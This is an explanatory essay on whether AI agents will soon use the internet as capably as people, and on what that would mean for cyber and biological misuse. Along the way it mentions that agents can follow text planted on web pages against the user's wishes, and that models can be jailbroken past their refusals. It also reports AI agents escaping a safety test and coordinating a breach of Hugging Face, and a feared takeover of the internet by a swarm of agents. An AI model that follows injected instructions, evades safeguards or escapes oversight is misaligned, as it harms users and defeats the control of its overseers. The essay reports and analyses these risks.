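# Could AI Systems Use the Internet as Capably as People Within Five Years, and What Would Follow for Cyber and Biological Threats?

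## What the forecast claims

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text, and now usually images, and produce text in reply. Developers have connected these models to web browsers and desktop computers, so that the models can click, type and fill in forms as well as explain how. Some AI developers and government officials expect this work to lead, within about five years, to systems that can do anything on the internet that a person can. They also expect such systems to make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and engineer pathogens.

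The forecast combines a claim about capability with a claim about harm, and either could be true without the other. An AI system might be able to do all of an office worker's online tasks but have safeguards that keep criminals from using it. Another might struggle to use ordinary websites yet be very good at finding flaws in software.

### Suleyman's test

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and ran the start-up Inflection AI in 2023, made an early, concrete version of the capability claim. He thought the industry paid too much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people's cognitive abilities. He proposed a nearer goal, "artificial capable intelligence", which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* defines as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention.

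Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" to find out whether a system qualifies. In Alan Turing's original test of 1950, a judge holds a text conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a machine. Suleyman objected that this measures only what a machine can say. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes his version, in which a system receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. It must devise a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and put the item on sale. In a conversation with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that September (The Economist, *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari*, 2023), Suleyman added that the system would also negotiate the price, have the goods shipped and collect the revenue. A person could do all of this from a desk with a computer and a telephone.

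In September 2023, Suleyman held both a two-year and a five-year forecast, which differed mainly in how much human supervision the system would have. Fortune reported that Suleyman expected a machine to pass within two years. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that month, Suleyman said the two-year estimate was for what was plausible "with minor human oversight". A person would still register the company and manage the bank account. The claim to Harari, which concerned 2028, was about a system working alone. In the transcript on VoiceTube, Suleyman calls it quite likely that within five years a system could do most of the task autonomously, though not all of it.

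The test is a lopsided measure of human ability, since few competent people could multiply their money by ten in a few months. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, remarked that success would mean superhuman performance, at least at making money. Luck would also affect the result, so a single pass or failure would prove little. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people define AGI, places Suleyman's proposal among the definitions based on economic value, and argues that choosing this standard is itself a value judgment. Later forecasts share the test's basic idea that a system should be judged by what it gets done.

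### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself can explain how to claim a refund on a train ticket, but to claim one it needs software that can read a screen and press buttons. An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop: it observes, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a browser, and observes again.

Suppose a user types, "Get my money back for Friday's train." Software opens a browser, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with an action, in this case a click at the point on the screen where the link to the user's bookings appears. The software makes the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats. The new screenshot shows a list of tickets, and the model selects Friday's. A few turns later it reaches the refund form, enters the booking number and chooses a reason from a menu. If the site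 rejects the form, the error message appears in the next screenshot and the model can try something else. The loop ends when the model replies with ordinary text for the user, such as the date the money should arrive.

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for software developers, describes the same cycle in five steps and compares the surrounding software to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes the equivalent for Claude, which has 17 desktop tools for actions such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and zooming in. Claude can also send several actions at once. If one fails, the software skips the rest and reports the failure, and the model makes a new plan. Nothing in the loop is specific to refunds, so the same software would also work for a tax return or a job application. This generality is why people forecast "anything online" rather than a list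 of particular services.

An agent sometimes stops because its developer's rules require it to. OpenAI advises developers to have the user take over for the last step of changing a password. It also advises having the agent ask the user immediately before making a payment, deleting something, messaging a third party or solving a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated visitors out. An agent that stops at the payment page may therefore be able to pay. Other failures occur because the model receives everything on the page as input, including text that a stranger has planted there. Anthropic warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow such text against the user's instructions. People fall for tricks on web pages too, but not always the same ones, which makes "as reliably as a person" hard to define.

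### Three readings of "as capably as people"

Human parity online means doing through an internet-connected computer whatever a competent person can do there, about as reliably. That still leaves room for at least three readings:

- *Website parity*: an agent can operate any website that a person can operate.
- *Remote-work parity*: an agent can finish the work that an employer pays a remote worker to do.
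- *Expert parity*: an agent can match the specialists who work online, each in the specialist's own field.

Website parity concerns errands like the refund. Agents already have most of the access they need, since OpenAI says its tool can reach the same sites, forms and workflows that a person can. It is still unclear how often an agent completes an errand without a mistake. Researchers can measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems.

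A job involves more than completing separate tasks. A claims handler at an insurance company fills in forms all day, but is also paid to notice when a claim looks wrong, chase a missing document for three weeks, and know when to ask a supervisor. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in a related way, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, although that definition is not limited to online work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the charter's wording leaves open which occupations count, to what quality, under how much supervision, at what cost and in what time. Any of these could move the forecast date by years. For example, if an agent handles nine claims in ten correctly but a person has to check all ten, one employer may call the job automated while another may see no saving.

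Expert parity is a more demanding standard still, and the best-known definition near it goes further. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could go online, operate a mouse and keyboard, and communicate in writing, speech and video, so it would have every interface that a person working remotely has. It could use them to give people directions, order materials and direct experiments more skilfully than the most capable humans in the world. It could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Developers could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except where the physical world or other software slowed it down.

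Amodei's clause about interfaces describes something close to website parity, but his clauses about skill, speed and number go well beyond what "as capably as people" ordinarily means. His own summary, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is a very different forecast from AI that will soon "use a computer like a person", even if both come with the same date.

The three kinds of parity need not arrive together or in order of apparent difficulty. A system could match specialists in mathematics and still get stuck on a badly designed calendar menu. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes progress so far as uneven and "jagged", and lays out three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the lowest level, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks; at the middle level, it matches most humans at most cognitive tasks; and at the highest, it outperforms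 experts at virtually all of them. Website parity might be possible even at the lowest level, since most websites take little skill to use. Remote-work parity seems to need something like the middle level, and expert parity the highest. The office attaches no probabilities to these levels and calls its scenarios planning tools rather than predictions.

Survey forecasts can differ by decades depending on which milestone respondents are asked about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The 69-year gap exists partly because full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines. Question wording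 may also contribute, since Sarma and colleagues note that it can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even within a single definition. The survey predates most of the progress in AI agents, so its dates are of limited use now. The gap between them is more informative, because both answers came from the same survey in the same year.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also makes separate forecasts for the full automation of coding and for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its two forecasters gave median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the full automation of coding.

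### From capability to harm

Suleyman also warned about biology in The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *Google DeepMind Co-founder* on 4 September 2023. His "darkest scenario", quoted in The Independent's *AI can help generate synthetic viruses and spark pandemics*, was that people would experiment with engineered pathogens that might end up more transmissible or more lethal, by accident or on purpose. He wanted to limit who can use the AI software, the cloud computing systems and some of the biological materials.

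Most of the debate since then has concerned *misuse*, harm that a person deliberately does with an AI system's help. That definition excludes the accidental half of Suleyman's scenario and any harm an AI system might cause without anyone directing it to. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he considered this undirected harm separate from misuse and about a decade away. Misuse was the nearer worry because it needs only a capable tool and a person with bad intentions.

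A capable tool does not by itself mean more danger, since libraries and search engines are tools too. In the same interview Suleyman pointed out that much of the relevant knowledge is already all over the web, and that one has to ask what new risk a model adds. Researchers call the answer *uplift*: the increase in what a person can achieve with AI help over what that person achieves with ordinary resources such as web search. In a trial, it is a simple subtraction:

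uplift = (success rate with AI and ordinary resources) − (success rate with ordinary resources alone)

If 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using web search, and 26 of another 100 complete it using web search and an AI model, the uplift is 6 percentage points. A model that answers every written question about the exercise correctly might still give no uplift if the beginners lack hands-on practice. Uplift also depends on who receives the help and which model gives it. Suleyman thought that AI could lower the barrier to making a weapon by helping a person past technical problems. But he judged that the release of Llama 2, a model whose parameters Meta had published for anyone to run, had not materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

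Whether uplift of a given size matters depends on the *threat model*, a stated account of who attacks, by what steps, and what stands in the way. According to IISD, an institute that follows international policy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 highlights threat modelling among other practices. Amodei's essay gives an example. He argues that the motive and the ability needed for a mass attack rarely occur in the same person. Someone with the skill to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill at random usually lacks the skill and the discipline. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable AI system would provide the missing skill by guiding such a person through the work, and that among the many people who might want to do this, sooner or later one would. He adds that AI might also let people who already have the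 expertise attack on a larger scale.

The argument could fail if there are fewer such loners than Amodei supposes, or if what stops them is a lack of materials and practical skill, which advice on a screen does not provide. It could also fail if developers manage to prevent their systems from giving dangerous help. Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood.

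AI agents that use the internet as capably as people would affect the threat of cyberattacks more directly than the threat of biological attacks, because a cyberattack can take place entirely online. An intruder can find a flaw in a company's software, break in and steal its data using only a computer, so such an agent could in principle carry out every step. A biological attack requires laboratory work at some point. The agent could give advice, order supplies or direct equipment that somebody has connected to a computer, but a person or a machine would still have to do the physical work.

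### When the five years end

A five-year forecast from 2023 ends in 2028, and one from December 2026 ends in December 2031. If someone repeats "within five years" each year without saying when the count began, the deadline keeps moving. In February 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, gave a new and much shorter estimate, that AI would fully automate most tasks that involve "sitting down at a computer" within 12 to 18 months (Fortune, 2026). In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive in as little as one to two years, though possibly much later.

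| Forecast | What the system would do | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023 | Pass the $100,000 test with minor human oversight | 2025 |
| Suleyman, September 2023 | Do most of the $100,000 test on its own | 2028 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Automate most professional tasks at a computer | February to August 2027 |
| Amodei, 2026 | Exceed the most capable people through every virtual interface | 2027 or 2028 at the earliest |

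Planners have the same difficulty with dates. In 2023 the Government Office for Science drew up its first scenarios for 2030, which it published in April 2025. By June 2026 it had replaced them because AI capabilities, investment and adoption had changed so much. Sarma and colleagues report that the survey median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. Of the four forecasts in the table, only the one for 2025 has reached its date.

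## The case that parity is near and the danger severe

People who expect severe harm from AI agents seldom write out their whole argument in one place. Their essays, interviews and official statements together supply five premises:

1. AI agents reach human parity online within about five years.
2. The skills that make an agent useful also serve an attacker.
3. Such agents reach people who mean harm.
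4. The obstacles that remain, such as laboratory work, do not stop all of those people.
5. Defences adapt too slowly to close the gap.

If all five hold, serious cyberattacks become more common, and eventually someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon that could kill millions. Amodei comes closest to defending the whole argument. Other AI leaders and officials have each addressed only part of it.

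### Why parity could come soon

Amodei bases his timing on *scaling laws*, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. In a January 2026 essay, he recalled that three years earlier AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By the time he wrote, some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to it. He granted that the trend might stop, but wrote that if it continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

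He also expects the trend to steepen, because AI writes much of the code Anthropic uses to build its next models. In January he thought a model might build its successor unaided within one or two years. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that progress had sped up drastically since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build new models.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI earlier over the past year. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In May 2026 he said in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he expected it around 2030 and now saw 2029 as possible. He called the coming year of AI agents "a little bit like a practice run". In October he gave a range of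 two to three years, which The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) translates to roughly 2028 to 2029.

In January, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like Einstein's (transcribed in Gary Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2026). He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. Booking a flight or running a payroll doesn't require that ability, so parity online should come no later than AGI in this sense. But Hassabis said in April that AI still lacked continual learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, and an online worker needs all of these.

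Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, uses a definition closer to parity online. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would also match the highest human achievements, would follow three to six years later. Legg would accept a system as minimal AGI only if it passed every test of typical human tasks and teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak point. Such a search would find a weak point in most human workers, so an agent might reach parity in the ordinary sense some time before it met Legg's standard.

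In mid-September 2026, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By late November he had raised his estimate to 65% for a date before 2028. The business magazine Inc. Russia linked the change to a series of scientific results that researchers had produced with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

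Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, predicts in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) that within a couple of years AI will manage almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. He expects its abilities to remain "jagged", or uneven, but even the weakest to be good enough for nearly all such work.

### Why the same skills serve attackers

The agent in the train-ticket example could, with different instructions but no new skill, file a thousand false refund claims. The security technologist Bruce Schneier makes the same point about expert knowledge in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*. Nobody can teach doctors to treat poisoning without teaching them how poisons work, and a model that can find a software flaw to repair it can also find one to exploit. In biology, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example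 of a system that helps a researcher analyse a dataset but may also make harmful experiments easier.

Schneier thinks computers have separated skill from ability. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. This was partly bravado, but they did have rare skills. Schneier contrasts them with "script kiddies", who ran attack tools written by others and understood little of what the tools did. He expects AI to enlarge this group enormously. He also argues that few doctors and engineers become murderers partly because their long training gives them a moral code along with their knowledge, and people who get the ability from a machine skip that training.

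### What an agent offers that a chatbot does not

A chatbot's user has to notice what went wrong and ask the right question next, while an agent at parity would do both itself. If it could also work alone for weeks, like the "powerful AI" Amodei describes, an attack would no longer depend on the attacker's patience or working hours.

Developers can also run many copies of an agent on the same computers that trained the model. To convey the scale, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in one country in about 2027. The copies could work on separate tasks or divide up a single one. Once a developer has paid to train a model, each extra copy costs only the computing time it uses, whereas a criminal gang has to recruit, pay and trust every new member. Amodei expects customers to rent copies as they need them, though he gives no price.

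When copies of an AI system are cheap to run, attacks that rarely succeed become worthwhile. Suppose a fraud succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A person making 20 attempts a day would wait 500 days, on average, for one success. Ten thousand copies making one attempt each would average one success between them.

Copies can also cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a safety test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board and 700 of them coordinated an attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was writing about agents that act against their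 developers' wishes rather than misuse. The incident is evidence that many copies can coordinate an intrusion, but not that a criminal could obtain or steer such a swarm.

Copying AI agents helps a biological attacker less than a cyber attacker. A million agents can read papers in parallel, but they share whatever laboratory their user has. Hassabis made a related point about legitimate science in October, when he said that AI can propose a hypothesis but somebody still has to check it by experiment (quoted in Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*).

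### How the systems would reach people who mean harm

Developers want to sell their systems to as many customers as possible, and a few of those customers will be malicious. In June 2025 Hassabis said one of his main worries was how to keep powerful systems from bad actors while letting good actors do "many, many amazing things" with them (Eadicicco and Stewart, 2025, *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). He favoured an international agreement but said geopolitics made one look difficult.

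Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei writes that users can "jailbreak" all models, or trick them into answering anyway. Anthropic therefore adds a *classifier*, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei considers Anthropic's classifiers highly robust, but they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, and no rule required them when he wrote the essay.

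Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can run or alter them privately. Schneier expects people to pass them around as they once did hacking tools, and thinks guardrails on commercial systems will fail in the long term. He claims that small open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading commercial ones. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because if open models trail by a year, the danger is only delayed by a year, unless defenders use that time well.

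### Why the remaining obstacles might not be enough

Amodei describes sceptics of the biological risk as retreating from one objection to the next. In 2023 they said that everything a model knew was already on Google. He replies that this was never true of certain key steps or much practical know-how. They then said that models could supply theory but not help someone through the whole process. In response, he cites Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025, which suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thinks models are approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science degree in another subject through the whole process. He compares this to technical support, in which an expert stays with a novice and corrects mistakes as they happen.

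Amodei's essay does not give the starting probability, so it is hard to judge the danger from a ratio like this. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance makes it only two in a million, whereas doubling a one-in-ten chance would be alarming.

Amodei thinks the strongest objection is that hardly anyone would want to carry out such an attack. A contagious weapon may infect the attacker and is hard to aim, and few disturbed people would have the patience for months of careful work. But he calls this "very flimsy protection". Terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in Tokyo, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher, seems to have carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei believes these attackers did not use a contagious agent because they could not make or obtain one. If he is right, AI would give such attackers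 that ability.

He adds that a motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". The reasoning is statistical. If *N* people have access to a system, and each has a chance *p* of attempting an attack and succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one success that year is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With invented figures of 10 million people, each with a one in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%. If better safeguards cut each person's chance to a tenth of that, the yearly chance falls to about 10%, but the chance of at least one attack over five years is 39%.

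The formula assumes that each person's failure is independent of everyone else's. If the same missing material or manual skill stops them all, *p* is close to zero for everybody and adding people hardly changes the result. Much of the dispute about biological weapons is over whether such a shared obstacle exists.

### Why defences might adapt too slowly

In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier AI models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The statement, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), says haste is needed because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, while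 many organisations install security updates slowly or run old software that no longer receives any. It adds that industrial systems with long update cycles are especially exposed.

The agencies wrote that AI would improve defence over time, and most of their advice was familiar: update software quickly, limit access, and rehearse the response to a breach. They did not say that AI would reach human parity online within months, or that attackers would win. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interprets the statement as predicting that advanced hacking models will be broadly available to the public within the year, but the official text contains no such sentence.

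Amodei is more hopeful about cyber defence than about biological defence. He thinks software defenders might keep up with attackers, given enough investment, because they can use the same AI. A pathogen spreads by itself, but defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations, usually after much of the damage is done. As evidence that even simple precautions have gaps, he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

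In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is also pessimistic about the speed of government. Congress can take several years to act, and he judged in June 2026 that even the more active policymakers were at least a year behind the technology. His chief evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments that spring. He thought that biological risks might "soon follow". *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that governments need a way to detect a similar jump in AI's biological capabilities before it happens, because otherwise they will have to decide who gets access to a model while its release is already under way.

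### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

| Who | When | What they said | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI is very likely within a few years, and brings a serious risk of a major biological attack | Capability and harm |
| Five Eyes agencies | June 2026 | AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months | Hacking capability and cyber risk |
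| AI leaders, to Axios | July 2026 | A deadly pathogen is the AI risk that worries them most | Harm, with no date or probability |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Capability |
| Hassabis, in Dublin | October 2026 | Hacking incidents could become major within a couple of years unless systems become more secure | Harm, on a condition |
| Legg | November 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | Capability |

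The distinction between a prediction and a conditional warning matters when reading Hassabis's two October statements. He predicted a date for AGI without attaching conditions. His warning in Dublin, reported in The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'* (2026), describes what could happen if companies and governments do too little, so he would not be proved wrong if 2028 passed without the harm he described.

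The fears that AI leaders express in private are even harder to treat as predictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that its writers ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen that spreads too widely and quickly to stop. The article does not identify these leaders, and it calls the scenario plausible but not likely. People can reasonably worry most about an outcome they consider improbable if it would be bad enough.

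The same industry has been more guarded in public. Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta signed a June 2026 letter published by the think tank FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. They see "a real possibility" that AI will erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. But they call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", and they ask only for a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The letter was written so that people with quite different views of AI could sign it, and the signatories include Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

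### If one premise is weaker than it looks

The argument is fragile because it needs all five of its premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. Proponents reply that the danger does not require every premise to be true in its strongest form.

The assumption of parity is the easiest to relax, because AI systems can become dangerous hackers before they reach it. The Five Eyes agencies were worried about models that existed or were about to exist in mid-2026. Restrictions on access can stop most people and still fail to stop a few. Even if defenders keep pace in cyberspace, which Amodei thinks is possible, the biological danger remains.

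The Federation of American Scientists uses a formula from national security planning: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI may raise all three by making attackers more capable, systems more complex and response times shorter. If each rose by half, risk would be about 3.4 times as high; if only two did, it would be 2.25 times as high. But the formula also supports the sceptics' case, because a single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. For biological attack, the difficulty of the physical work is the most likely reason a factor would stay that low.

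Amodei's last reply is that a possible death toll in the millions justifies serious preventive measures even if the risk is uncertain. Someone can accept this case for precaution while doubting that an attack will happen. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". His forecast of harm applies if those choices are not made.

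## The case that the forecast or the danger is overstated

Some people who reject the five-premise argument doubt its first premise, that AI agents will be able to use the internet as capably as people within about five years. Others accept that premise, at least for the sake of argument, but doubt that severe harm would follow.

A person can doubt the forecast without doubting the danger, or the reverse. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, is close to doubting only the forecast. He accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly, but fears that it will quickly become dangerous in many fields. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan is closer to doubting only the danger. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces him as someone who thinks AGI may already have arrived but doubts it will cause disasters. Kaplan considers extinction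 caused by AI about as likely as an alien landing. But he also lists biological warfare among the real threats to humanity, and his remarks about machines have little bearing on what a person might do with a machine's help.

### Capability, reliability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the best-known version of the first doubt. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, will change society over decades, through human institutions that have time to adapt. They argue that building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and that the adoption of those products is slower still.

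The first delay is between capability and reliability, because an AI system may be able to do a task long before it can do it every time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare chess with driving. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let them make millions of mistakes on public roads. Booking travel is less dangerous, but mistakes still cost money, so agents cannot freely learn by trial and error there either. Much of what an office worker knows is also unwritten, and an agent may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

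Benchmarks can hide this delay. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests legal knowledge in a form that is easy to mark. A legal filing is harder to mark because preparing it takes judgment, and good lawyers may disagree about the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to score are generally the least like professional work, so high scores lead people to overestimate what AI can do in a job.

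They have since tried to measure reliability directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years. They gave each agent every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers. One of their measures is whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it attempts a task:

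consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose two agents both score 70% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first completes the same 70 tasks every time and fails the other 30, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is only 0.16. An employer could safely give the first agent the 70 tasks it can do, but somebody would have to check all of the second agent's work.

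Accuracy rose sharply over the two years, but reliability improved much less. Narayanan put the gain in reliability at five or ten percentage points in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate progress on a simulated customer-service desk and hardly any on GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

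These results are a weaker guide to late 2026 than to early 2026, because the newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released better ones. The two benchmarks also cover only a small part of online work. Consistency must rise as accuracy approaches 100%, because fewer failures remain. By the formula above, an agent that averages 90% must have a consistency of at least 0.64, and one that averages 98% must have at least 0.92. The first doubt therefore depends on how long agents will take to eliminate their last few per cent of errors on ordinary tasks.

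Even some people who expect very rapid progress think this could take years. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon transforms the world. It says none of them would be very surprised if an AI system still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book London by mistake. An AI agent might get lost in the website's menus, fail to book anything and then report success. The forecasters thought developers would plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

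The second delay is between reliability and adoption. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A popular comparison may overstate how much faster AI is spreading. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, whereas only 20% had adopted personal computers within three. Chatbots were easier to adopt because they can be free, while computers were expensive, and the 40% includes people who use a chatbot once a month on the same footing as people who use it all day.

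Software engineering may show why automating a task does not automate the job. In his July talk, Narayanan estimated that writing and debugging code had been only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, which AI had not sped up. He also noted that machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, but the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

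The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, that would not refute the first premise, because an agent that can use every website as well as a person has reached parity whether or not any employer uses it. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts about jobs, such as Suleyman's prediction that AI will automate most computer work by 2027, but only the delay in reliability matters for parity.

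### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Narayanan and Kapoor said in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team that their normal-technology view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. The term means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They did not expect strong AGI that soon, and thought people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

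By July 2026 Narayanan was more open about the limits of the view. He called it correct and useful "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that designs its own successors. He took the companies pursuing this seriously and thought they might achieve some version of it in the laboratory. (The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that it would lead to runaway progress.) He agreed that AGI had arrived in one sense, since existing models could eventually transform the economy without further improvement. But he expected the transformation to take a couple of decades, because a company can't solve the problems of reliability, regulation and unwritten knowledge by releasing a better model.

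One of his arguments is weaker now. He said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" of great science, in which someone connects ideas from distant fields. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics and presented his explanations as hypotheses. The scientific results that Inc. Russia linked to Legg's higher estimate in November make creativity a less convincing barrier to human-level AI, though they do not show that an agent can book a flight reliably.

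Narayanan and Kapoor say new evidence has also changed their views on safety. In 2025, they expected unreliable AI to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. In September 2026, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the breach, but that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and think standards for how those companies are run should be a key way to slow development to a safer pace. They remain cautiously optimistic that methods of control can keep up if companies and governments invest in them.

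### Why capable AI might not lead to many more attacks

Slow adoption gives little protection against criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to Thompson. A hospital may have to retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator before using an AI system, but someone attacking the hospital does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's case that the danger of catastrophic misuse is overstated therefore depends on a separate claim that society can protect itself well enough even when attackers have capable AI.

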